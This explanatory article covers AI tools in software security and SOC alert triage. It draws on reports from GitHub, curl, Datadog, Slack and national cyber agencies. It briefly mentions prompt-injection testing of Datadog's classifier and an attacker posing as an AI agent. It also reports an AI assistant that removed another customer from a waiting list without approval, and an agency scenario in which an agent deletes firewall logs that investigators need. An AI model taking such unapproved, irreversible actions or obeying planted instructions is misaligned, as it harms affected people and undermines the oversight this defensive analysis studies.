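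GitHub later let the model suggest possible flaws itself, and published the totals, which OpenAI's account lacks. The model suggested 1,003 issues across 40 repositories. A separate audit task with stricter instructions marked 139 of them as exploitable, and removing duplicates left 91. Researchers inspected all 91 by hand, rejected 20 as false positives and 52 as too minor, and kept 19 as serious enough to report.

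In all 20 false positives, the evidence was sound but the model had overlooked something, such as a protection in the browser or a second layer of login checks. Most of the reviewers' rejections concerned severity. The researchers then added a task to filter out minor flaws. It removed about half of them but also marked down a couple of borderline flaws that the researchers had chosen to report. They preferred to keep the filter loose. The totals leave out missed flaws, since GitHub does not report a human check of the 864 suggestions that the model rejected.

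Datadog, which sells monitoring software, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and wants to catch the malicious ones. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes BewAIre, a system in which a model reads the changes in every pull request and classifies them as benign or malicious. Security engineers see only the pull requests it flags, each with a written reason. The system splits very large changes into pieces and flags the whole pull request if it classifies any piece as malicious.

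An early version of BewAIre had a false-positive rate above 10%, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week at Datadog's current volume. Six months of work on prompts and test data brought the rate down to 0.03%, or about three a week. For several of those months, BewAIre ran in shadow mode, in which the team judged its alerts as true or false but did not yet rely on them. Colleagues also attacked it with prompt injection, hiding instructions to the model in the text it reads.

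Datadog reports an accuracy above 99.3%, but a model that called every pull request benign would also score well, because almost all of them are harmless. Balanced accuracy is more useful because it averages the share of malicious changes caught and the share of benign ones let through. Datadog reports a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, so the system could have missed up to 13% of the malicious changes in the test set if it passed every benign one. It did catch every malicious commit from a collection of known attacks on software packages.

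Datadog requires a colleague to approve each pull request, even when BewAIre classifies it as benign. An alert brings in another person to watch for attacks, but that person may arrive too late. On 27 February 2026, an attacker presenting itself as an AI agent opened a malicious pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) shows that an automated workflow ran the attacker's command 17 seconds later, and the alert arrived 16 seconds after that. This command failed, but a second pull request, opened 18 minutes after the first, succeeded within 15 seconds.

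Nobody could have reviewed either request in that time. Because permissions were restricted, the attacker could add a harmless branch to the repository but could not change the main code, and no secrets leaked. The incident response team used the alerts to find the vulnerable workflow, and Datadog merged a fix the same day. For attacks that start when a pull request opens, human review helps with the investigation but cannot replace limits on what the automation may do.

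### Why a passing test does not settle the review

The obvious test for the Outline flaw is to log in as an editor and try to add a group with administrator rights, which the application should refuse. A patch that corrects only the function for adding groups will pass. But the test doesn't call the function for removing groups, so an editor could still shut a group out of a document. To notice this, the reviewer has to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

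A patch can also pass by forbidding too much. If it changed what the edit permission means across the whole application, the attack would fail, but ordinary editing might fail too. OpenAI's agents test for effects on normal behaviour, although these tests only cover uses that a person or model thought of. The company advises customers to put generated patches through their normal review and also run its automated code reviewer, to avoid regressions (new faults in things that used to work).

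Reproducing a flaw is similarly limited, because it shows how the software behaves but not that the behaviour is wrong. GitHub's researchers give the example of a command-line tool designed to run whatever script the user supplies. A test can easily make it run a hostile command. That may be a bug, but an attacker gains nothing from it, because anyone able to use the tool this way can already run any script.

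In the worst case, an AI tool reports correct code as a flaw and suggests a change that would introduce the vulnerability it warns about. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one such finding from Anthropic's scan of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that Stenberg founded and leads. A test based on the same misunderstanding would have passed, so only somebody who knew what the code was supposed to do could reject the patch with confidence.

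### What unchecked findings cost: the case of curl

curl runs in many billions of installations, but when Stenberg (2025) described its process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, its security team had seven members. They assessed three or four reports a week. Each took hours or days and usually several people, and most turned out not to describe a security problem.

By then, many reporters were using language models and sending in whatever the models produced. CoClaw, a website that has retraced the episode, cites a July 2025 post in which Stenberg wrote that a report typically took three or four team members between 30 minutes and three hours each. Only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. A sender might write a report with a model in a few minutes, but on those figures the team spent 1.5 to 12 hours on it, or 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability.

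Stenberg tried to make reporters check their own reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, he added a form that asked whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could return the next day with a new account. Publicly shaming reporters helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

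The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the workload remained. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15% or 16%, and many of the others described real bugs. In a talk that October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he noted that better reports take longer to assess, because a made-up function is quick to disprove while an accurate description of an obscure bug needs thought. Once the team has confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick.

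The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that they used the time to review waiting pull requests, improve documentation and return to neglected code. Handling the reports had delayed this work, and counts of false positives don't measure that delay. He did not yet know whether the pause had left users exposed to any serious flaw, but thought it unlikely.

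Models are still poor at judging whether a bug is also a vulnerability, the decision that matters most to curl. In May 2026, as quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg was amused that a report from Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three were false positives about documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug.

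The scan by Anthropic in November was much larger. An automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, with a report for each, a way to reproduce it and in many cases a suggested patch. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 were useful as bug reports, and Stenberg called their quality high, but about 11% correctly identified a vulnerability. Part of the difference is that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the reported bugs were still pending.

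AI findings that skilled people have checked can be highly accurate. In August 2026, after other AI systems had reported no further vulnerabilities in curl, the security company AISLE submitted 29 findings, of which 28 were valid and 24 led to published vulnerabilities, according to a press release by AISLE (2026). Stenberg, quoted in the release, praised the accuracy of the company's findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. The company was advertising its product, and curl's stricter standard makes its results hard to compare with Anthropic's. Even so, the case suggests that checking findings before submission can spare maintainers much work. It also shows that code can still contain vulnerabilities after an AI tool reports none.

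OpenAI similarly pays security researchers to validate findings and remove duplicates before they reach open-source maintainers. It does this through Patch the Planet, a programme that curl has joined.

curl has meanwhile opened its own review to more people. During one week in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, Stenberg wrote in his weekly newsletter of 24 October 2026. The team decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public. As he explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), a maintainer labels each new report for assessment, anyone may comment, and the team then records either a severity or a verdict that there is no vulnerability. Outsiders can challenge that verdict with a good argument. The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, because some were submitting AI-written changes that they did not seem to understand.

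In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that he can't ignore the reports because some of them describe real vulnerabilities. But after sorting through Anthropic's 45 findings, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part in the scans if the results stayed so trivial.

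## How do an AI agent and an analyst share alert triage?

The main question in dividing up alert triage is who may close an alert. An alert leaves the queue as soon as a tool closes it, and usually nobody looks at it again, whereas a patch waits until somebody merges it. Agents can already do much of the searching and writing. Whether they should also close alerts without review depends on how many attacks they miss, how common attacks are among the alerts, and how much harm a missed attack does.

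### One alert from start to finish

When a single long prompt proved unreliable, Slack's security engineers divided the investigation among several agents. Each agent is a separate call to a model, with its own instructions and a fixed output format:

- The director asks questions and decides when the investigation is finished.
- Four experts search for answers. They cover logins and permissions, cloud infrastructure, source code and configuration, and information about known threats.
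- The critic checks the experts' findings against the evidence they cite.

The experts read the most raw data, so they run on the cheapest model. The director runs on the most expensive model and receives only a condensed version of that data.

Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes how this system handled a real alert. The alert fired because a developer's computer appeared to be loading a kernel module, code that runs with full control over the operating system. Attackers can use such modules to hide malware.

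The director first read the alert. An account with full administrator rights had started a script on a development workstation. The director noted what it needed to find out, including the user's role, the type of computer and which logs would cover it.

The director then had the experts query the logs. In the opening phase, it puts its questions to all the experts so that no data source is missed. Once it has identified which experts can contribute, it questions one expert at a time. In this case, an expert retrieved 6,046 events from the user's session, which showed that the script had run while the developer was installing a software package.

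Context about the company explained the administrator rights. This was a personal development environment, where Slack gives developers those rights by design.

The critic then scored each finding between 0 and 1. It can look up the exact search behind a finding and the data it returned. A score of 0.9 or more requires support from several sources and no contradictions, while anything below 0.5 counts as speculative or misguided. The critic assembled a timeline from the credible findings and scored it 0.83. It also listed gaps. The logs had not captured the login that started the session, the command that began the installation was unknown, and one expert had failed to find the parent process because it searched with the wrong field name.

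About nine minutes after its first note, the director proposed classifying the alert as a false positive. The detection rule had matched the letters "kmod" in a script's file path, but the computer had not loaded a module. The director therefore recommended making the rule more precise.

The last step is to close or escalate the alert. The earlier steps only read data, so an analyst can still correct a mistake. An analyst reviewing the report should pay more attention to the gaps in it than to the score of 0.83. The missing login would matter a great deal if an intruder had started the session, and the analyst could check this by messaging the developer.

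The critic's scores give a rough idea of how often the experts are wrong. Of 170,000 findings, the critic rated about 26% below plausible, including 15% that it judged to have no evidence or to misread the evidence. These are one model's ratings of another model's work, not a measured error rate. Slack acknowledges that the review could give a false sense of assurance. To reduce that risk, Slack uses a stronger model for the critic and instructs it to judge only the submitted findings.

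In another investigation, the alert concerned a sequence of commands that turned out to be part of routine monitoring. An expert had assessed the handling of credentials as secure, but the critic saw one exposed in the command line of a related process. The director refocused the investigation and recommended escalation, and Slack's engineers passed the problem to the team that owned the service. If the agents had only had to decide whether the original alert was a false positive, they could have closed it correctly and left the credential exposed.

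Dividing triage among several agents can reduce false positives, but it takes longer. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar team of agents with a single agent that had the same tools. The team of agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent, but its median time per alert was 152 seconds rather than 45. The system cautiously escalates an alert if any of its specialised workflows recommends it, but the main results do not include recall, which a security team would need to know before letting the system close alerts. Four of the seven researchers worked for the company Fluency Security.

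### When is it cheaper to close an alert without review?

Suppose an agent recommends dismissing an alert. The team can have an analyst check it, or it can let the agent close it. Three quantities determine which is cheaper:

- *p* is the probability that the alert is a real threat, even though the agent wants to dismiss it.
- *L* is the cost of missing a real threat.
- *c* is the cost of a check.

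Checking an alert costs *c* whether or not the alert is real. Closing it without review costs nothing if it is harmless and *L* if it is real, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the alert is real. The team should close the alert without review only if *p* × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c* / *L*. If a check costs $10 and a missed real alert costs $100,000, *p* must be below 1 in 10,000.

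A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. The agent escalates 5% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, or about 500, and analysts read everything it escalates. The table shows, for two levels of recall, what happens to the alerts the agent doesn't escalate.

| | 95% recall | 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats among the dismissed alerts, per day | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alerts dismissed per day | About 9,491 | About 9,492 |
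| Chance that a dismissed alert is real | About 1 in 19,000 | About 1 in 9,500 |
| Expected cost of closing them all | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of checking them all | About $94,910 | About $94,915 |
| Cheaper choice | Close | Review |

The two choices cost the same at a recall of about 90.5%. A small difference in recall can therefore reverse the decision, although the agent dismisses almost the same number of alerts either way. Even at 95% recall, where closing is clearly cheaper, the SOC would miss about 180 real threats a year, which a head of security might reasonably refuse to accept.

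The least certain assumption behind this result is the cost of a missed alert. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. A cost of $100,000 per miss would fit that estimate if about one missed alert in 49 led to an average breach. If every missed alert led to one, the agent would need a recall of about 99.8% before closing alerts became cheaper.

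The example also assumes that all misses are equally harmful and that each real alert belongs to a separate attack. In practice one attack often triggers several alerts, so an agent that misses one may still escalate the next.

In this calculation, the reviewer also has perfect judgement. If analysts recognised only 80% of the threats the agent had dismissed, checking would cost about $94,915 and prevent $80,000 of losses at 90% recall. Closing the alerts unchecked would then be cheaper even with the weaker agent. A team in this position has a reason to improve its review before abandoning it.

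A SOC that lacks the staff to check every dismissed alert has to choose which ones to check, and choosing well can cost much less than treating all alerts alike. Suppose that at 95% recall, all the missed threats are among 1,000 dismissed alerts of one type, such as unusual administrator logins. Checking those 1,000 costs $10,000 and prevents the expected $50,000 in losses, and the agent can close the other 8,491 without review. The team should apply the rule to each type of alert separately, because an average over the whole queue can hide a type that the agent handles badly.

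To do this, the team needs to know the recall for each type. Missed attacks rarely come to light on their own, so it has to audit a sample of closed alerts to estimate how many were missed.

Companies may let an agent close fewer alerts than the invented SOC, where it closes about 95%. TRM Labs' *Scaling Security in the Age of AI Part 2* describes the blockchain analytics company's system, which automatically closes 17% of incoming security alerts and escalates the rest with added context. Closing fewer alerts automatically limits the number of unchecked decisions, but it is safe only if the team has chosen alerts that don't need an analyst's review.

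### Does searching the logs improve the verdict?

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) compared a model's immediate verdict on an alert with its verdict after searching the logs. The researchers, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour periods of logs from the same web server in a public dataset. One period included scanning, password guessing and an attempted break-in, and the other was presumably harmless.

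In the single-shot version, the model received the alert and a short statistical overview of network events, then had to give a verdict. The step-by-step version started with the same information but continued as follows:

1. A model chose up to four prepared database queries. It could add one of its own, and it also had to pick keywords for a text search of the other logs.
2. Ordinary software checked the queries and ran them.
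3. A second call to the model summarised the results.
4. A third call gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round of searches.

The researchers ran each version 100 times with each of four models on each set of logs.

| Model | Attack, single shot | Attack, step by step | Harmless activity, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% uncertain | 100% malicious | 100% uncertain |
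| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% uncertain, 1% benign | 94% malicious, 6% uncertain | 89% benign, 10% uncertain, 1% malicious |
| Qwen3 30B | 65% uncertain, 35% benign | 95% malicious, 2% uncertain, 3% benign | 85% benign, 14% uncertain, 1% malicious |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% benign | 81% malicious, 15% uncertain, 4% benign | 52% benign, 48% uncertain |

No model recognised the attack from the overview alone. The paper describes these failures as benign verdicts, but its results show that most were "uncertain". In a SOC, an uncertain verdict can send the alert to an analyst, whereas a benign one may close it.

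The improvement is large, but it comes from a single attack. Each model saw the same case 100 times, so Claude's 94% measures how consistently it recognised that attack, not what share of different attacks it would catch. The models were also small and cheap, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024. Newer models may do better on the overview alone, or make fewer mistakes once they can search.

The step-by-step version also had more evidence, because only it could retrieve details such as 286 failed logins for one user. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* nevertheless says that the data were the same and attributes the difference almost entirely to the structure around the model. The experiment supports letting an agent search before it decides, but it can't show whether three separate calls work better than one call with the same log entries.

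The analyst's workload depends largely on how often the agent is uncertain about harmless alerts. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but never closed the false alarm, so analysts would still have to look at every alert, although they would have a summary to start from. Qwen would have closed most of the false alarms, but also the real attack in three runs out of 100. A team that only compared how often the two models labelled an alert "malicious" would miss this difference in workload.

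### How agents come to dismiss real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of what goes wrong during an investigation. It introduces ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded activity through real monitoring software. An agent receives one alert and has to find any further evidence itself. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belong to a multi-stage attack.

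The researchers tried five ways of organising an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In the simplest, the model made up to three searches and gave a verdict. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, the lowest share of the five. A majority vote among three separate investigations missed 54.2%. When the model verified its own conclusion by writing and answering questions, it missed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text per alert as in the simplest approach.

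Many of the mistakes followed a search that returned nothing. One approach, which chose each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong computer or the wrong hour. The expert at Slack made the same kind of mistake when it used an incorrect field name, but the critic noticed it.

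Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors. In the approach with verification questions, it corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. The model usually reinterpreted evidence it already had instead of finding more. A second review by the same model using the same evidence is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check.

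In four of the five approaches, the agents also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. A careful team would want the opposite, because an analyst will read an escalated alert but may never see a dismissed one.

These failures suggest that an analyst should check dismissals that follow investigations that found no records. Across the five approaches, 211 of these 1,148 dismissals were wrong, so an analyst would have found an attack alert in more than one of every six. An analyst could also use disagreement between agents. Reviewing every alert that at least one of the five approaches escalated would have raised recall to 88%, but would have meant reading 27% of all alerts. All five approaches missed the remaining 26 attack alerts, so a dismissal is not necessarily safe even when the agents agree.

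Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the decision or asks for more evidence. It can dismiss an alert only if the investigation was sufficiently complete or found positive evidence that the activity was harmless.

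With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert, far less than the $10 check in the invented example.

The debate between agents probably contributed less to this result than the design suggests. The deciding agent overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts. It never escalated an attack that the first agent had proposed to dismiss. In a test on 300 of the alerts, the first agent working alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, though it raised more false alarms. Its instructions were to treat dismissal as the more serious decision and to try other searches when the first ones found little, which may explain much of the improvement in recall.

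The benchmark also makes the task easier because two detection rules, both triggered by web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts without a false alarm. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same scenario. In a second scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, an encouraging result from a small sample. In the main test, it missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights, so its high overall recall is weak evidence of how well it detects rarer stages of an attack.

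Given the same instructions, five freely available models had recall ranging from 9% to 100% on the 300-alert test, and the one with 100% recall also raised many false alarms. A team that changes its agent's model therefore cannot assume that the old results still apply.

Under the closure rule, whether AIDA can close the alerts it dismisses depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmark, seven of the 1,017 alerts it dismissed, or about 0.7%, belonged to the attack. This is roughly 70 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, so at the invented costs an analyst should check every dismissal. But if the same error rates held in the invented SOC, where only one alert in 1,000 is real, a dismissed alert would have about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being an attack, so the agent could close it.

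During an attack, real alerts make up a larger share of the queue, so a dismissal that was safe enough the day before may no longer be. It would make sense to stop automatically closing alerts from the affected systems until the attack is over.

### The agent as an assistant on real tickets

A team can save time with an agent without letting it close alerts. At a university SOC in the United States, two doctoral researchers worked as entry-level analysts and built an assistant called the SOC AI Companion. They had noticed that much of a shift went into copying values between browser tabs, while judgement took little time. The Companion does the copying. Using tools that can only read data, it checks the reputation of an outside address, finds the internal computer that contacted it, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report.

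In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed the Companion on eight real tickets. A researcher handled each ticket once by hand and once with the Companion, and was faster with the Companion on seven of them. The total time fell from about 105 minutes to 68, a 36% reduction that the paper rounds to about 40%.

The order of work had a large effect. On the four tickets that the researchers first investigated by hand, using the Companion took 56% less time. On the four where they used the Companion first, it took only 4% less, because they already knew the case when they repeated it by hand. A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt at each ticket, which took about 16 minutes on average by hand and 10 with the Companion. This still suggests a saving of about 37%, but it compares four tickets with four different ones, and the people using the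 tool had also built it.

One ticket took nearly 15 minutes with the Companion and about 10 without it. The researcher used the Companion on the first attempt, and had to work out how to read encoded data in the network traffic that the usual decoders could not read. They already knew how when they repeated the ticket manually. The Companion did not cause the delay, but it didn't help much with the decoding either.

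In another case, the analyst corrected the Companion's verdict. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request. The Companion called the activity malicious and recommended isolating the server, based on the alert's description and the outside address's bad reputation. The analyst asked it to look at the traffic. The request was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, which had triggered a rule about a database function of the same name. The Companion then changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The agent should have checked the traffic itself, and the analyst's request prevented an unnecessary interruption to the server.

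*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months of fieldwork. In the last four months, the researchers opened the Companion to other analysts, who were experienced and could choose whether to use it. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused the Companion's output in the report that closed the ticket. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. This figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes, so it is less precise than a timed experiment.

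Analysts were more willing to use reports that they could check easily. The Companion presents its evidence in the format that analysts already used, and the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts could also edit its instructions, and some kept several versions for different investigations. According to Banstola and colleagues, analysts who shaped its behaviour more were also more comfortable trusting it. Customisation may not have caused that trust, since people who already like a tool may be more inclined to customise it. A high rate of reuse also does not prove that the reports were right, because an analyst can paste a wrong report into a ticket.

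If such reports make checks faster without making them careless, they can also make review cheaper than auto-closure. In the invented SOC, at 95% recall, checking all the dismissed alerts cost $94,910 and letting the agent close them cost $50,000. If an agent's report halved the cost of a check to $5, checking them all would cost about $47,455, slightly less than auto-closure with the same agent and recall.

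## Which response actions need a person's approval?

An agent that mistakes the nightly backup for data theft wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time if it can only write a report. If it can also isolate the backup server, the company loses that night's backup. A wrong containment step affects the business immediately, and a wrong shutdown can stop a company from trading. But waiting for approval is also risky, because an attacker can move from one computer to the next in the meantime.

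### Four tests for an action

Four questions help a team decide whether an action should wait for a person:

- Can someone undo it, and how quickly?
- How many systems or people does it touch?
- How strong is the evidence?
- What does delay cost?

Even a small action can be impossible to undo. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. It removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse the change. Even when a team can restore a system, some of the harm remains. For example, customers who left while a shop's payment service was down may not return.

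The four answers can be combined to compare acting at once with waiting for a person. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *W* the harm a mistaken action does before someone reverses it, and *D* the extra damage a real attack does while the tool waits. The average harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* from acting at once and *p* × *D* from waiting, so acting at once does less harm on average if *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). The answers to the first two questions determine *W*, the third *p* and the fourth *D*.

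The table uses invented costs and assumes that damage grows steadily during the wait.

| Action | *W* | *D* for a one-hour wait | Act at once if *p* exceeds | Same, for a five-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one laptop | $200 | $5,000 | 4% | 32% |
| Shutting down a payment service | $300,000 | $100,000 | 75% | 97% |

A team that can get an answer in five minutes can reasonably ask for approval much more often than one that needs an hour. The comparison also assumes that the person decides correctly, which makes asking look better. Real damage rarely grows steadily; a password, for example, can be stolen in an instant. The result is therefore more useful for comparing actions than for setting exact limits.

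### Five actions, from collecting logs to stopping a service

| Action | Undoing it | Who is affected | Evidence | Cost of delay | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting logs | Nothing to undo if the logs stay in-house | Nobody directly | Any alert is enough | Logs may expire, or the attacker may delete them | Run alone |
| Blocking a known malicious domain | Minutes | Anyone who uses the domain | Strong, if the domain is on a list the team trusts | Infected computers keep receiving instructions | Run alone |
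| Isolating one laptop | Minutes, plus lost work | One employee | Varies | The attacker may reach other computers | Run with a right of reversal |
| Locking an executive's account | Minutes, if the executive can reach the SOC | The executive and everyone waiting for their decisions | Often ambiguous, such as a login during a trip | Stolen email or fraudulent payment orders | Block new sessions at once, ask before locking |
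| Shutting down a production service | Possibly hours, and lost orders stay lost | All its customers | Seldom conclusive early on | Can be very high | Wait for approval |

Few practitioners would object to an agent that searches logs without approval. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, told IT-Online that gathering evidence needs little or no approval. Practitioners are more likely to disagree about where the logs may go. Logs can contain passwords and personal data, and a company cannot take back what it has sent to an outside provider. A team could let the agent collect logs without approval but require approval before any of that data leaves the company's systems.

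The risk of blocking a "known" malicious domain depends on how it was identified. If the domain is on a blocklist that the team has checked, a person effectively approved the block when choosing the list. If the agent itself judged the domain malicious, the block could cut off a legitimate partner, as one SOC manager feared. Attackers can also send their instructions through popular public services that employees may need for their work, so blocking one of those services should wait for a person's approval.

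Slankamenac would let a tool isolate a single laptop within seconds when the evidence is clear. He suggests managers accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of such automatic actions will be mistakes that someone reverses by hand. At 200 isolations a month, two to four employees would be disconnected by mistake. That seems tolerable if someone is on duty to reconnect them. It may not be if the laptop controls a factory machine, so the team needs a list of exceptions before it turns on automatic isolation.

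Analysts already disagree about automatic account locking, and mistakes in either direction are more harmful when the account belongs to an executive. An intruder who isn't locked out could order payments, while a mistaken lock could hold up a deal. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which sells managed security services, described a milder precaution to PCQuest, in which the tool stops the user from opening additional sessions while analysts investigate. This leaves any existing session open, so a full lock that a person can reverse makes more sense if the account is already sending suspicious payment orders. Some practitioners would lock an executive's account as readily as anyone else's, because an exemption gives attackers a reason to target executives.

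A production service should normally stay up until an authorised person decides otherwise. This rule is hardest to defend when a service is leaking customer data by the minute. To prepare for that case, the team could agree with the service's owner beforehand that the tool may disable the export function if it confirms a leak, while a shutdown of the whole service still needs approval.

### The Microsoft lockouts of April 2025

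Over the weekend of 19–20 April 2025, an automatic security measure locked people out of their accounts at many organisations that used Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing logins. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, a newly released Microsoft app that looks for leaked passwords and revokes logins it considers compromised had mistakenly flagged legitimate users as high risk.

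SOCRadar reported that Microsoft attributed the problem to a logging mistake. The company had recorded short-lived tokens, which keep users signed in, instead of only data about them. It then invalidated the tokens, which triggered the lockouts and false alerts about leaked credentials. Microsoft said this affected a small percentage of users. The explanation involves no language model, but an AI agent with the power to lock accounts could cause the same kind of damage.

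Each of these locks would pass the four tests fairly well. It affected one person, an administrator could reverse it, and a leaked password is a good reason to act quickly. The harm came from the number of locks. All the alerts had the same cause, so a hundred alerts were no stronger evidence than one.

One safeguard is to limit how many actions a tool can take without approval. The tool might lock up to five accounts in ten minutes, then page an analyst before it locks a sixth. This could slow the response to a real attack, which may involve many accounts at once. But an analyst who sees six similar alerts together can check whether they share a cause, which a tool that handles them one by one may miss.

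The right to reverse an action is also of little use to someone who does not know what carried it out. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its writer used the audit log to trace his own blocked account to a Microsoft app he had never come across. The app had appeared in his organisation's system at 05:00:42 and acted on his account at 05:01. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave users differing explanations.

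### What national cyber agencies advise

The most detailed official guidance on agents that take actions is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that the people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

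The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has permission to do both, so it destroys the records that investigators would need.

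The Australian agency's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) similarly advises security teams to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". In uncertain cases, the AI should propose containment for human responders to review. The agency also wants human approval for irreversible recovery steps, such as rolling back data.

The advice is hard to apply. The Australian agency asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which include isolating a laptop. The most workable reading lets a person approve a type of action in advance, with limits, instead of approving each case. The joint guidance is stricter, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet the Australian guidance, also from May 2026, envisages AI running several response plans in parallel "at machine speed", with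 people overseeing the high-impact decisions.

The joint guidance also recommends that an agent stop and escalate when it is uncertain. This is a safe default when the action is deleting data, because the data stays where it is, but for containment it is safe only if somebody responds soon.

### What should an approval request contain?

An approval request should give someone who has just woken up enough information to decide without repeating the investigation. In the invented example below, an agent has already stopped a finance chief's account from opening new sessions and now proposes to lock the account.

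| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Lock the finance chief's account and end its open sessions |
| Evidence for | A login from a new device abroad at 02:10; five minutes later, a new rule forwarded email to an outside address |
| Evidence against | The executive's calendar shows a trip to that country, and the login passed the second security check |
| Not yet known | Whether the executive created the forwarding rule |
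| Expected effect | No email or payment approvals; two payments due at 09:00 may be late |
| How to undo it | The analyst on call phones the executive, then unlocks the account, which takes about five minutes |
| Who may approve | The incident lead on call, or the deputy |
| If nobody answers | The tool locks the account after ten minutes and pages the head of security |

The evidence against the action gives the incident lead a real decision to make. Almost anyone would approve the lock if the request left out the calendar entry. The entry helps the lead see that the forwarding rule is the main reason for suspicion and that a phone call might settle the matter. Each item should link to the log search behind it. These details don't prevent careless approval, but they give a careful reader something to check.

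In the last row, if nobody answers within ten minutes, the tool acts without approval, and the person goes from being in the loop to being on the loop. That is reasonable for locking an account that an analyst can unlock in five minutes. If the proposal were to shut down a production service, an unanswered request should go to the next person on the list, and the service should stay running.

Who should approve an action depends on who understands its consequences. An analyst can judge whether a laptop is infected, but may not know that the server next to it runs the company's payroll tonight. Slankamenac wants business leaders to say beforehand which processes the company must keep running. Security staff can then build those limits into the system.

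Software also has to enforce the approval, because a prompt only guides the agent. Slankamenac says an agent should not be able to disable an administrator's account without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent credentials for a high-impact action only when it needs them. If these credentials cover one action on one account and expire soon afterwards, an agent with approval to lock one account cannot use them to disable a whole department's accounts. This also limits what an attacker can achieve by planting text that pushes the agent towards a harmful response.

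### How fast does a response need to be?

Slankamenac argues that requiring a person to approve every step brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. Brockman wants OpenAI to detect and respond "at machine speed". Both cite attackers' use of AI, and the example defenders now mention most comes from OpenAI.

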